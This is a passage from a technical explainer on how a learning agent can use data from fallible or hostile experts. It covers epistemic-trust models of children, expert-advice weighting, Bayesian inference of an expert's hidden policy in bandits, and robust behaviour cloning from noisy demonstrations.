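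The learner can estimate β in two ways. One is to estimate the payoffs from the recorded rewards, then find the β that best explains the expert's choices. This worked poorly for very deliberate experts, because their records contain few examples of the actions they avoid. The other is to measure how concentrated the expert's choices are, since a high β concentrates them.

λ is a harder problem. In a single environment the expert has a single set of beliefs, so even a learner that knew both the beliefs and the true payoffs would have only one example of the expert's error. The designer has to supply λ, perhaps from the same expert's record on other tasks.

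### Knowledge and helpfulness

Psychologists have a model that does allow for hostile experts. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, use it to explain how young children decide whom to believe about the name of an object. An informant in this model has two traits. They are either knowledgeable or not, and either helpful or not. The informant forms a belief about the right label and then says something:

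- A knowledgeable informant believes the true label, and an ignorant one believes one of the *n* possible labels at random.
- An informant who believes *b* says label *l* with probability proportional to P(*b* | *l*)^*h*, where P(*b* | *l*) is the chance that the listener would come to share the belief after hearing *l*. Helpful informants have *h* = 1 and unhelpful ones have *h* = −1.

Informants usually say what they believe if they are helpful and something else if they are not. The child sees only the informant's label and uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the true label and the informant's knowledge and helpfulness.

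Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments on four-year-olds, and it reproduced the main finding of each:

- Children would rather ask an informant who has named familiar objects correctly, and the preference weakens when the better informant makes some mistakes too.
- They prefer their own teacher to a stranger, but switch if the teacher gets familiar objects wrong and the stranger gets them right.
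- When three of four informants agree on an unfamiliar object, children side with the majority and later tend to trust its members more than the dissenter.
- When a puppet has looked under two cups and points to the one with the sweet, children follow it. After a warning that the puppet always lies, 77% choose the other cup.

Across the four, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the children's choices. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the team set some of the children's starting beliefs by hand, such as 95% confidence that their teacher was helpful and knowledgeable, and only 10% confidence that the puppet was helpful after the warning.

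Three-year-olds behave much like four-year-olds in the first three experiments, but in the fourth they keep following the puppet even after the warning. Shafto and colleagues attribute this to a change in how helpful children expect people to be. The prior probability of helpfulness that best fits the data is 0.9 at age three and 0.6 at age four, and the younger children also hold the belief more firmly. The team acknowledges that the three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". The team also fixed the prior on knowledge at the four-year-olds' value when fitting the younger group, so this analysis could not have shown a change in how knowledgeable children expect people to be.

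Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, let both priors vary. They fitted the model to 24 sets of results from 11 studies, with participants aged from eight months to adulthood. Expectations of helpfulness again became weaker and more flexible with age, while expectations of knowledge showed no clear change. This supports the original explanation, although they note that the result comes partly from including studies in which an informant clearly knew the truth and misled the child.

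### One informant, wrong three times out of four

Suppose an informant answers four two-option questions and gets three wrong. Under Eaves and Shafto's simplified rules, a knowledgeable informant is never wrong if helpful and always wrong if deceitful, so this one must be ignorant. An ignorant informant is wrong half the time, whether helpful or deceitful, because contradicting a random guess produces another random guess.

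Taken literally, these rules leave only ignorance, since one correct answer rules out deceit. Shafto and colleagues avoid such abrupt conclusions by letting an informant's traits vary between questions. A simpler remedy is to let knowledgeable informants slip one time in ten, so that the helpful one is wrong 10% of the time and the deceitful one 90%. The probability of three wrong answers and one right one, in the order they occurred, is then:

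- 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 for a knowledgeable and helpful informant
- 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for an ignorant one
- 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 for a knowledgeable and deceitful one

The answers almost rule out an informant who is both honest and knowledgeable, but they barely help distinguish ignorance from deceit, so that distinction depends mainly on the priors. The next table assumes a 60% prior probability that the informant is knowledgeable.

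| Prior probability of helpfulness | Ignorant | Knowledgeable and deceitful | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 84% | 15% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 41% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 55% | 72% |

A learner with the three-year-olds' prior should treat this informant's next answer as almost uninformative, while one with a prior of 0.3 should lean quite strongly towards the option the informant rejects.

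The prior matters less in cases further from the boundary. Four wrong answers out of four favour deceit over ignorance by about 10 to 1, and two out of four favour ignorance by about 8 to 1. The number of options also matters. On four-option questions, a guesser is wrong three times in four, so three wrong answers out of four would be the expected result of guessing.

More answers at the same error rate would suggest that the informant is neither a guesser nor a deceiver, since 30 wrong out of 40 is about three standard deviations from what either would be expected to produce. The model cannot represent someone who sincerely holds a false belief, because its ignorant informants guess afresh each time. A doctor who consistently follows a wrongly learned rule would therefore look deceitful. The model also cannot represent a strategic liar who tells the truth to build trust, an extension that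 Shafto and colleagues leave to future work.

To tell ignorance from deceit, the learner needs some questions with known answers, or a reason to think the informant knows the truth. Agreement between informants can partly replace known answers. Eaves and Shafto calculate that three informants who are guessing have a one in nine chance of all picking the same one of three objects, and about a one in 6,600 chance of doing so four times in a row. The calculation fails if the informants copy one another or share a misconception.

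### Weighting experts by their past losses

A learner that can see how well every expert's advice turns out may not need a model of the experts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues cite Cesa-Bianchi and others (1997) and Auer and others (2002) for such expert-advice algorithms. In a standard version, every expert starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the loss from following that expert's advice and η sets how fast the learner reacts. It then follows each expert with a probability proportional to their weight.

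If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the designer picks a suitable η, the learner's expected total loss over *T* rounds exceeds that of the best of *M* experts by at most √(*T* ln *M* / 2). With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 34. The guarantee requires no assumption about why experts err, and it holds even if an adversary picks the losses. But it compares the learner only with the best expert available, so it is of little use when all the experts are bad.

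The basic algorithm can only ignore a bad expert, but the designer can add an imaginary expert who always gives the opposite advice. With η = 0.5, the informant who was wrong three times out of four gets a weight of 0.22, and the imaginary opposite gets 0.61. The learner then goes against the informant 73% of the time, without determining whether the informant is ignorant or deceitful.

An informant's motive starts to matter when circumstances change. An ignorant informant who is allowed to look under the cups becomes reliable, but a deceitful one who looks gains the knowledge needed to mislead. The four-year-olds avoided the puppet's cup after a warning, before the puppet had misled them. An algorithm that used only past losses would have had no basis for avoiding the cup.

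Much expert data also can't be used with these algorithms because it lacks the losses they need. Hospital records, for example, show what happened after the chosen treatment but not what would have happened with the alternatives. Bandit versions estimate the missing losses, but the learner has to choose some of the actions itself, and the guarantee weakens as the number of actions grows. If the learner sees only outcomes and not the expert's actions, it has no advice to follow.

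The table gives a starting point for each kind of data. It leaves out experts whose skill varies by situation; modelling them requires a separate β or knowledge estimate for each kind of case. It also doesn't solve the general problem that behaviour alone is not enough to separate an expert's rationality from their goals.

| What the learner can see | Expert model | What else it needs | Main danger |
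|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes without actions | Free distribution with a Dirichlet prior | The outcome probabilities of every action in each possible world | Several worlds fit equally well |
| Demonstrations or preference labels without results | Noisy rationality | β, ideally from calibration on a known goal | The learner mistakes a consistent bias for a preference |
| Demonstrations with rewards, followed by the learner's own trials | Deliberateness and knowledge | An outside estimate of λ | The expert is hostile |
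| Answers to questions, some of which the learner can check | Knowledge and helpfulness | A prior on helpfulness | Sincere false beliefs look like deceit |
| Advice from several experts, with the loss from each piece of advice | None; weight experts by past losses | Losses after every round | All the experts are bad |

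## Inferring the world and the expert's policy from outcomes

If a learner sees only an expert's outcomes, a low success rate could mean that even the best action often fails, or that the expert often picks a worse one. The naive learner considers only the first explanation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues have the learner consider both by inferring a free distribution over the expert's actions together with the world.

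In this setting, the learner and the expert work on the same bandit problem at the same time. In each round, the learner takes an action and sees its outcome. It also sees the outcome of the expert's action, but not the action itself. A doctor would be in this position if she knew which of a colleague's patients had recovered but not what he had prescribed.

### What the learner takes for granted

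The learner does not know which world it is in, but it knows how often every action would produce every outcome in each possible world. This is a strong assumption. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) considers learners that lack this knowledge and must infer the hidden actions from observations made before and after each one. Without further assumptions, these learners can fit the data perfectly and still get the actions wrong. For example, if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner can predict what comes next without referring to actions at all. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) shows that a learner can recover the actions from differences between demonstrators if it knows which demonstrator produced each record and the demonstrators differ only in how often they choose each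 action.

The previous section's assumption that the expert's policy is fixed excludes experts who are still learning. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer the changing beliefs of such experts from their actions, without using rewards.

An expert who is assumed unable to fabricate outcomes can still be hostile and choose bad actions. The earlier impossibility result on biased offline data suggests that the learner needs some limit of this kind to benefit from the data at all. Another version of that paper, *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024), shows that with a useful bound on how far the records may differ from the real payoffs, a learner can outperform a standard algorithm that ignores the records.

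### Updating on an outcome whose action is hidden

The learner begins with a probability for every combination of a world *w* and an expert policy π. It treats the two as independent at first, so this probability is P(*w*)P(π), with a Dirichlet prior for π. When the expert gets outcome *y*, Bayes' rule gives

P(*w*, π | *y*) ∝ P(*w*) P(π) Σ π(*a*) *p*(*y* | *a*, *w*),

where *p*(*y* | *a*, *w*) is the probability that action *a* produces *y* in world *w*. The sum is the policy-weighted average from the previous section, known as a mixture likelihood. For one of its own trials the learner knows the action, so it multiplies by *p*(*y* | *a*, *w*) alone.

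If the learner could see the expert's actions, updating a Dirichlet prior would be easy, since each action would add one to its own count. When the actions are hidden, the learner can't tell which counts to raise, so an exact update must account for every way of assigning actions to outcomes. With 20 actions and ten outcomes, there are 20^10 assignments, or about 10 trillion, for every world. Merging assignments that give the same counts reduces this number, but it still becomes unmanageable for long records.

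The learner also can't avoid the difficulty by keeping separate beliefs about the world and the expert, because the two are independent only at the start. After a run of poor outcomes, a world where the best action works well is plausible only if the expert is careless.

### The two worlds with an unknown policy

The two-world example is small enough to solve exactly. In World 1, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 20%. In World 2, A succeeds 30% of the time and B 60%. The expert's policy is a single number, the share of rounds in which they take A. Suppose the learner starts by treating both worlds as equally likely, and every value of that share as equally likely.

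The learner again sees 55 successes in 100 outcomes. This rate fits both an expert who takes A half the time in World 1 and one who takes B five times in six in World 2, yet the odds are about 2 to 1 for World 2. Depending on the expert, the success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90% in World 1, but only from 30% to 60% in World 2. Because World 2's probability is concentrated on a range less than half as wide, an observed rate in that range is more likely in World 2 and so, by Bayes' rule, is evidence for it.

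This advantage is limited because no set of outcomes, however large, can raise the odds for World 2 above 7 to 3, the ratio of the first range's width (70 points) to the second's (30 points). The next table compares the two learners when successes occur at exactly the expected rate.

| True world | Expert | Successes in 100 | Naive learner's odds | Odds with an unknown policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
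| World 1 | Always takes A (best) | 90 | 7 × 10^9 to 1 for World 1 | 2 × 10^10 to 1 for World 1 |
| World 1 | Takes A half the time | 55 | 3 × 10^17 to 1 for World 2 | 2 to 1 for World 2 |
| World 1 | Always takes B (worst) | 20 | 4 × 10^44 to 1 for World 2 | 16 to 1 for World 1 |
| World 2 | Always takes B (best) | 60 | 3 × 10^13 to 1 for World 2 | 1.2 to 1 for World 2 |
| World 2 | Always takes A (worst) | 30 | 7 × 10^36 to 1 for World 2 | 1.2 to 1 for World 2 |

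In the third row, a wholly adversarial expert in World 1 fails more often than any policy would in World 2, so its failures reveal the true world. The odds in favour of World 1 are only 16 to 1 after 100 outcomes, because a success rate of 20% could still be bad luck at a true rate of 30%, but they exceed 10^11 to 1 after 1,000 outcomes. The learner needs no separate rule for inverting this expert's data, because the inversion follows from Bayes' rule.

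A cleverer saboteur would therefore take A some of the time. Taking A between one seventh and four sevenths of the time keeps the success rate between 30% and 60%, which is possible in both worlds. The learner still ends up with odds of at most 7 to 3 for the wrong world, which a few trials of its own can overturn.

The fourth row shows the drawback of this caution. A flawless expert in World 2 succeeds 60% of the time, but so would a mediocre one in World 1, so the learner remains almost undecided. The designer could instead use the competence prior from the previous section, with α set to 8 for the better action in each world and 2 for the other. This raises the odds for World 2 in the fourth row to only about 4:1. It also raises the odds for the wrong world in the second row from 2:1 to about 13:1, because the competence prior gives a low probability to an expert who errs half the time.

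**Adding the learner's own trials.** For the expert who is wrong half the time in World 1, the expert's outcomes gave odds of 2 to 1 for World 2. At those odds, a learner that uses Thompson sampling tries A about a third of the time. Suppose it has tried A ten times, with nine successes. This result is 3^9 / 7, or about 2,800, times as probable in World 1 as in World 2. Combined with the expert's outcomes, it gives odds of about 1,400 to 1 for World 1. The naive learner would still be at nearly 10^14 to 1 for World 2 after the same ten trials.

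The learner can now also infer the expert's policy. In World 1, 55 successes in 100 imply that the expert takes A about 50% of the time, give or take 7 percentage points. The learner needs both the expert's outcomes and its own trials for this estimate, because the outcomes alone are not enough and the trials contain no information about the expert.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that some environments with different best policies look identical to a learner that only observes. The learner can tell them apart by taking a single informative action.

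**Selected outcomes.** The calculation depends on the expert's outcomes being real and on the learner seeing all of them. In World 2, an expert who always takes B could withhold five out of six failures, leaving a record with a 90% success rate. A hundred outcomes from that record would give odds of about 10^10 to 1 for World 1, even though all of them are real. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, show more generally that an attacker can steer a Bayesian learner's beliefs just by deleting and repeating true observations.

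### Approximating the posterior with particles

For larger problems, Jarne Ornia and colleagues use particles. Each particle is a specific guess at both the world and the expert's policy, such as "World 1, with an expert who takes A 90% of the time", and has a weight. The learner draws many particles from the prior. When an expert outcome arrives, the learner multiplies each particle's weight by the outcome's probability under that particle, which is the sum in the formula above, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The probability of a world is the total weight of the particles that contain it.

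Their analysis assumes that this approximation is accurate, which depends on having particles close to the truth. Suppose the learner in the two-world example has only three:

- World 1, with an expert who takes A 90% of the time (83% successes)
- World 1, with an expert who takes A 10% of the time (27% successes)
- World 2, with an expert who takes B 80% of the time (54% successes)

If the expert is in World 1 and takes A half the time, the third particle fits the observed 55% almost perfectly. After 100 outcomes, the learner favours World 2 by about 30 million to 1, when the correct odds are 2 to 1. A learner that models the expert too coarsely can become as overconfident as one that doesn't model the expert at all.

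Larger particle sets also deteriorate as data accumulate. In *Regenerative Particle Thompson Sampling*, Zhou, Hajek and colleagues (2022) observe that the weights of all but a few particles shrink to zero. If the true world is not among the particles, the learner's average regret may never reach zero. The researchers periodically delete the lowest-weight particles and create new ones close to those that remain, which improved results on every bandit problem they tried. This would probably not help the learner with three particles, whose only remaining particle is in the wrong world. A designer should at least give every world its own wide spread of policies and check that the results don't change when the number of particles doubles.

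### Choosing between a trial and an expert outcome

Jarne Ornia and colleagues limit the learner to updating on one sample per round, either its own or the expert's. The learner receives the reward from its own action whichever sample it uses, so the choice affects only what it learns. It chooses the source with more mutual information about the best action.

Mutual information is the amount by which a learner can expect one quantity to reduce its uncertainty about another. Write *a*\* for the best action and H(*a*\*) for the entropy of the learner's beliefs about it. The mutual information between *a*\* and an outcome *y* the learner has not yet seen is

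I(*a*\*; *y*) = H(*a*\*) − Σ P(*y*) H(*a*\* | *y*),

where H(*a*\* | *y*) is the entropy that would remain after seeing *y*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A learner that considers two actions equally likely to be best has one bit of uncertainty, and a sample that settled the matter would carry one bit of information. The definition is equivalent to

I(*a*\*; *y*) = Σ P(*a*\* = *b*) D(P(*y* | *a*\* = *b*) ‖ P(*y*)),

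with the sum running over the actions *b* that might be best. An outcome is therefore informative to the extent that its probabilities depend on which action is best.

The measure comes from *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), which uses it to choose actions rather than data sources and explains why the target should be the best action rather than the whole world. A shop that can display as many products as it likes to a customer with unknown tastes does best by displaying everything and letting the customer choose. A system designed to learn the customer's full ranking would start hiding their favourites to find out what they would buy instead, and would lose sales to gain information it doesn't need.

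For its own trial, the learner averages the mutual information over the actions that Thompson sampling might pick. For an expert outcome, it averages over its beliefs about the expert's policy. In the two-world example, before any data have arrived, the values are:

| Sample | Expected information about the best action |
|---|---|
| The learner's own trial of A | 0.30 bits |
| The learner's own trial of B | 0.12 bits |
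| The learner's own trial, chosen by Thompson sampling | 0.21 bits |
| One outcome from an expert known to be flawless | 0.09 bits |
| One outcome from an expert with an unknown policy | 0.007 bits |

The outcome is far less informative when the learner doesn't know the expert's policy. The learner must then average over every policy the expert might be following, which makes a success only slightly more probable in World 1 (55%) than in World 2 (45%).

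**When the expert's outcomes are uninformative.** In the earlier case of two drugs, the better of which is known to cure 80% of patients, the best action has the same outcome distribution in every world. Each divergence in the second formula is then zero, so a flawless expert's outcomes don't help identify the better drug. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the same holds slightly more generally. The distribution may differ between worlds, provided its average over the worlds where A is best matches its average over those where B is best.

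The learner's own trials can break this balance. Suppose the better drug cures either 80% or 60% of patients and the worse one cures 40%. Either drug, A or B, could be the better one, and all four combinations are equally likely. The success rate of a doctor who always prescribes the better drug would show whether that drug cures 80% or 60% of patients, but not which drug it is. Now suppose the learner gives A to ten patients and five recover. That result is about one-eighth as probable if A cures 80% of patients as it is if A cures 60% or 40%. If 80% of the doctor's patients recover, the doctor is therefore probably prescribing B, so the doctor's outcomes now help identify the better drug.

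In the original two-drug case, the learner would learn more from an expert who always prescribes A out of habit than from a flawless one, if it knew about the habit. It could then tell directly from the cure rate whether A is the 80% drug or the weaker one.

### The algorithm step by step

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the full procedure Algorithm 2. The learner first draws particles from the priors and then repeats these steps:

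1. Find the probability that each action is best by adding up the weights of the particles in which it is.
2. Estimate the mutual information of its own next trial by simulating outcomes from the particles.
3. Do the same for the next expert outcome, using each particle's guess at the expert's policy.
4. Update the weights on the sample from the source with the higher estimate.
5. Rescale the weights, and replace particles if too few still matter.

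The learner makes the choice before looking at either outcome. It could instead look at both and keep the one that leaves it more certain, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that this would make the comparison very noisy. It would also bias the learner towards samples that happen to look conclusive.

Their formula for step 3 replaces the expert's policy with a single average, a shortcut that designers should avoid. It treats beliefs about the world and the policy as independent, which they no longer are after the first expert outcome. After 55 successes in 100, the learner estimates that the expert takes A about 50% of the time if this is World 1 and about 21% if it is World 2. It predicts about 54% or 55% successes either way, so the next outcome can give it almost no information about the world. The shortcut uses the overall average of 31% in both worlds, so it predicts 42% successes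 in World 1 and 51% in World 2 and overstates the expected information by a factor of about 40. Designers can fix this by computing each world's prediction from that world's particles, which the learner already has.

**Looking one step ahead.** The rule counts only what the next sample will show about the best action, not what it will show about the expert's behaviour, even though learning this could make later expert outcomes more useful. In the two-world example, the first expert outcome provides 0.007 bits, but an endless record would provide 0.37 bits on average, because the success rate might turn out to be one that only World 1 can produce. Two trials of A provide 0.49 bits, so the learner is right to prefer its own data here. When trials are less informative, a learner that compares single samples could keep rejecting an expert whose full record would have identified the best action.

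This learner also doesn't choose actions for what they would reveal about the best action, since it still uses Thompson sampling to act. Russo and Van Roy describe a bandit in which one action is never the best, but its payoff reveals which action is. Thompson sampling never takes that action, so it has to test the others one by one.

### Tests with a flawless expert

The team first tested the rule with an expert who always took the best action and a learner that assumed this. They used the same numbers of worlds and actions as in the earlier tests of naive learners, and ran each experiment 50 times.

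In one set of worlds, the same outcome distributions were assigned to the actions in different orders, so the best action had the same outcome distribution in every world. Learners that used only the expert's outcomes learned nothing, and their regret kept growing at a constant rate. The learner that compared mutual information chose its own data consistently.

The second set was the nearly uniform worlds from the earlier tests. Learners that began with 2,000 expert outcomes had almost no regret from the start. When the learner had to choose between sources as it went along, its regret after 2,000 rounds was 12% lower than that of learners restricted to one source and 8% lower than that of learners restricted to the other.

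The third set was the same except that the best action in the true world always produced the outcome 2. Seeing five expert outcomes in advance was enough to eliminate regret. A learner that chose its source had 99% less regret after 500 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling.

These gains fit a bound that Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove for learners that start with a flawless expert's data. Over *T* rounds, the expected regret of Thompson sampling is at most

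*C* √(*T* × [H(*a*\*) − I(*a*\*; *data*)]),

where *C* is a constant that depends on the problem. If the expert's data remove half of the learner's uncertainty about the best action, the bound falls by 29%. The bound doesn't apply to flawed experts, because it relies on the learner interpreting the data correctly.

### The test with an expert who is often wrong

The test of Algorithm 2 itself used 500 possible worlds and, to limit the number of particles required, 20 actions. The expert took the best action with probability one half and otherwise picked an action at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared three learners:

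- One used only its own data.
- The naive learner chose between sources by mutual information, but assumed that the expert was flawless.
- The modelling learner used Algorithm 2.

In the shuffled worlds, all three learners did about equally well, because the two that had a choice ignored the expert. In the other set of worlds, the naive learner had persistently high regret. The modelling learner avoided this by turning to its own data. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that it had learned to identify the expert's flaws.

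The test was especially harsh on the naive learner. According to the paper's text, these were worlds of the third kind, where the true best action always produces outcome 2 (the figure caption calls them asymmetric). A learner that believes the expert is flawless must rule out the true world as soon as it sees any other outcome, which this expert produces nearly half the time, and no later evidence can raise that world's probability from zero. The result confirms that naive trust can be disastrous, but it is weak evidence of how much modelling would help when the misspecification is milder.

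### Rejecting the expert or learning from them

The modelling learner succeeded in this test by safely rejecting the expert's data. It avoided the harm that the data did to the naive learner, but so did the learner that used only its own data. To show that modelling recovers value from a flawed expert, the modelling learner would have to outperform the learner without expert data, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not report that it did.

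If these were worlds of the third kind, the expert would have produced the outcome 2 a little over half the time, whereas in any other world each outcome has a probability of about 1% whatever the expert does. If ten expert outcomes included five 2s, a rough calculation with a flat prior over the expert's policies gives odds of more than 100 to 1 for the true world against the other 499 combined. A learner that processed those ten outcomes correctly would have known the best action almost at once.

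The one-step rule may have led the learner to ignore the expert without inferring the expert's policy. In the two-world example, before the learner has seen any data, its own trial is worth about 30 times as much as an expert outcome because it doesn't know the expert's policy. Such a learner picks its own data from the first round and never updates its beliefs about the expert. Its choices look the same as those of a learner that has detected that the expert is misleading. The experiment measured regret rather than the policy the learner inferred, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

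A simple change would be to let the learner update on both samples in every round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues restrict it to one because this simplifies the analysis, and the restriction makes sense if processing a sample takes a lot of resources. Otherwise the learner loses information by discarding either sample. If it models the expert correctly, a second sample can't make its beliefs worse in expectation, and it would gradually learn from the expert's outcomes how far to rely on them.

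A learner seems able to get useful information from flawed sources when it can see their actions. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, study the reverse case, in which a learner sees what other agents do but not their rewards. For each agent, the learner multiplies its own probability that an action is best by a measure of how often that agent takes the action. It then scores each resulting policy, along with its own, on how well the policy agrees with the learner's experience and how clearly it prefers one action, and follows the policy with the best combined score.

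They tested this on bandits with ten actions, the best of which succeeded 90% of the time. When the other agent acted at random or always took the worst action, the learner soon fell back on ordinary Thompson sampling. When the other agent was still learning, and did so no better than Thompson sampling, the learner had less regret than it would have had alone. It also gained from a group of three agents that could each use only three of the ten actions, even though only one of them could use the best action.

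The comparison is not entirely fair to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, because actions are easier to use than outcomes. If an agent favours three actions, the learner has a shortlist to test, even if the agent is mediocre. A learner that sees only outcomes must infer something about the world before it has any idea which actions to try.

The team also did not test Algorithm 2 on an adversarial expert. Their adversarial tests used only naive learners and drew the bad outcomes from the best action of a false world. No action in the true world may have had the same outcome distribution, so the adversary was probably fabricating outcomes, which Algorithm 2 assumes is impossible. A fair first test would use an adversary that chooses only bad actions. In the two-world example, the learner handles that adversary well but has more trouble with one that mixes good and bad actions so that the success rate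 fits both worlds.

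## Weighing and rejecting demonstrations from an unlabelled pool

A learner that sees the expert's actions doesn't have to infer them from outcomes, but it still has to decide which ones to copy. Demonstrations often come from several people in one pool, with no labels showing which are sound. In this section, the learner sees only situations and actions. If it also knew who gave each demonstration, it could compare the demonstrators, as the next section explains.

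Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, describe such a pool as a mixture. If *c* is the contamination share, action *a* in situation *s* occurs with frequency

P(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *c*) G(*s*, *a*) + *c* B(*s*, *a*),

where G describes the good demonstrations and B the bad ones. A learner that matches the pool perfectly reproduces the mixture. In a situation that good and bad demonstrators reach equally often, it copies the bad ones with probability *c*, however large the pool.

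The samples alone can't show which demonstrations are good. A pool with 60% good demonstrations and 40% bad ones looks exactly like one in which that 40% is good and the 60% is bad. To tell them apart, the learner can assume that good behaviour is common or consistent, compare the pool with a small set of trusted data, or train a policy and find out which demonstrations helped it. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that more than half of the samples are good, an assumption they call typical for learning from noisy data.

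### Trusting the most common action

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, repeat ordinary cloning with changing weights. In every round the learner looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ *w*(*s*, *a*) log π(*a* | *s*),

with the sum running over all recorded pairs. In the first round every weight is 1, which is plain cloning. After that, the weight of a pair is the probability that the previous round's policy gave to its action, so actions that are unusual for their situation count for less.

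Suppose that 60% of the recorded actions in some situation are "left" and 40% are "right". Plain cloning, the first round, goes left 60% of the time. The second round weights each sample by the probability that this policy gives its action. The weighted totals are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for left and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for right, so the new policy goes left 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the time. The third round weights the original samples by the new policy, which gives 0.6 × 0.69 for left and 0.4 × 0.31 for right, or 77% left. Each round multiplies the odds of left by 1.5, so the policy goes left 88% of the time after five rounds and 98% after ten.

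The probability of an action after *k* rounds is proportional to its original frequency raised to the power *k*. For a noisily rational expert, this multiplies β by *k*. The procedure can therefore turn a careless expert's data into a careful policy without estimating the value of any action, but if β is negative, it makes the policy favour bad actions more strongly.

Sasaki and Yamashina assume that the expert normally acts well but at each step has a small, constant probability of switching to worse behaviour. They acknowledge that in practice this probability often depends on the situation. Their full method splits the pool into five parts, trains a neural network on each and averages the networks' probabilities. With five rounds, this takes about 25 times as much computation as plain cloning.

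The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots, with some of a trained controller's actions replaced by random or constant ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the controller scores 1, a single cloned network scored 0.20 on average in one comparison and the full method scored 0.75. Much of the gain came from averaging several networks. Five networks cloned without reweighting scored 0.44 together, while a single network with reweighting scored 0.37.

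Sasaki and Yamashina's method can work even when clean actions are not a majority. In another of their tests, they pooled batches in which between 5% and 100% of the actions were random, making slightly over half of the whole pool random. The method still matched the controller on all three robots they tried. Random actions scatter across the whole range, so the controller's actions can form the highest peak without being a majority. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) is therefore a little too strict in describing the method as assuming that the bulk of the samples are clean and optimal.

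Bad actions can also form the highest peak. Suppose 70% of the samples are sound but vary, with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% cluster around a distant wrong value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy flexible enough to fit both groups would give the wrong cluster 30% of its probability in the first round, 65% in the second and 89% in the third. This fits Sasaki and Yamashina's finding that their method did worse when the bad action was constant than when it was random.

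If the 40% who went right were correct, their share would still fall to 31%, then 23%, and reach 12% after five rounds. The method would do the same to a minority of doctors who had read the new evidence while most of their colleagues followed an outdated rule.

The weighting can also suppress the moves that a cloned policy needs to recover from its own small errors. An action's weight depends on how common it is in a given situation, so it isn't penalised just because the situation is rare. But a neural network doesn't keep every situation separate. Suppose that in 2% of the driving situations that a network treats as alike, the car is drifting off the road and the driver steers sharply back. The probability of steering sharply falls from 2% in the first round to 0.04% in the second and less than 0.001% in the third.

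### Rejecting whole demonstrations

Human mistakes rarely look like random actions scattered through an otherwise sound performance. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, point out that a struggling novice may return to the same situation repeatedly. Wrong actions can then outnumber right ones in that situation even if most of the demonstrations are good. One way to avoid this problem is to give each demonstration a single weight.

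Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, choose the weights by solving

min over *w*, max over π, of Σ *w*(*d*) H(π; *d*),

where H(π; *d*) is the average entropy of the policy's choices in the situations that demonstration *d* contains. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to *M*, the number of demonstrations the designer expects to be trustworthy. The inner step finds the most random policy that still matches the weighted demonstrations on a set of chosen features. The outer step then shifts weight towards demonstrations that leave this policy less random. Demonstrations that contradict one another make the policy unpredictable, so the method favours a group that agrees.

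Hussein, Crowe and colleagues tested this method on two simple simulated control tasks, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*. They made adversarial demonstrations by replacing the trained controller's action with the opposite one. The method gave these demonstrations zero weight and performed as if they were absent, until they outnumbered the correct ones. It then did about as badly as a random policy. In a small grid world, by contrast, they could detect random demonstrations even when these outnumbered the correct ones, because random demonstrations disagree with each other as well as with the correct ones.

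Low entropy can be misleading even when most of the demonstrations are correct. Suppose nine people demonstrate how to cross a junction. Five do it correctly, three by one route and two by another, while the other four all make the same wrong turn. If *M* is 4, keeping the four wrong demonstrations gives a policy with zero entropy. Keeping any four correct ones gives an entropy of at least 0.81 bits, so the method keeps the wrong ones.

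**BED.** Sojib and Begum call their own method BED. It trains a policy and the weights together by minimising

Σ *w*(*i*) × (average squared difference between the policy's actions and those in demonstration *i*).

The weights again lie between 0 and 1, and they must add up to a share *m* of the pool, the designer's guess at how much of the pool is sound. Without this requirement, the learner could get a perfect score by setting every weight to zero. All the weights start at one half. Demonstrations that the policy predicts poorly lose weight, which lets the policy fit the others better. The weights end up close to 0 or 1. A second term penalises demonstrations whose path differs from the weighted average path. BED then removes the rejected demonstrations, and any imitation method can train on the rest.

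The method assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and resemble one another more closely. Sojib and Begum collected 1,200 demonstrations. Most of the errors came from 15 people who had never worked with robots and who controlled a robot arm by tilting a phone. But each test used only 70 to 150 demonstrations, of which 20% were bad. Almost all the good ones came from an expert, usually the paper's first author. The next table gives the results for pools in which the bad demonstrations were failed attempts by lay users.

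| Task | Bad demonstrations BED kept | Success with no bad data | Success with 20% bad data | Success after BED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 1 of 20 | 99% | 71% | 90% |
| Move a can | 4 of 30 | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 7 of 20 | 57% | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 2 of 14 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick up a spoon (real robot) | 1 of 20 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

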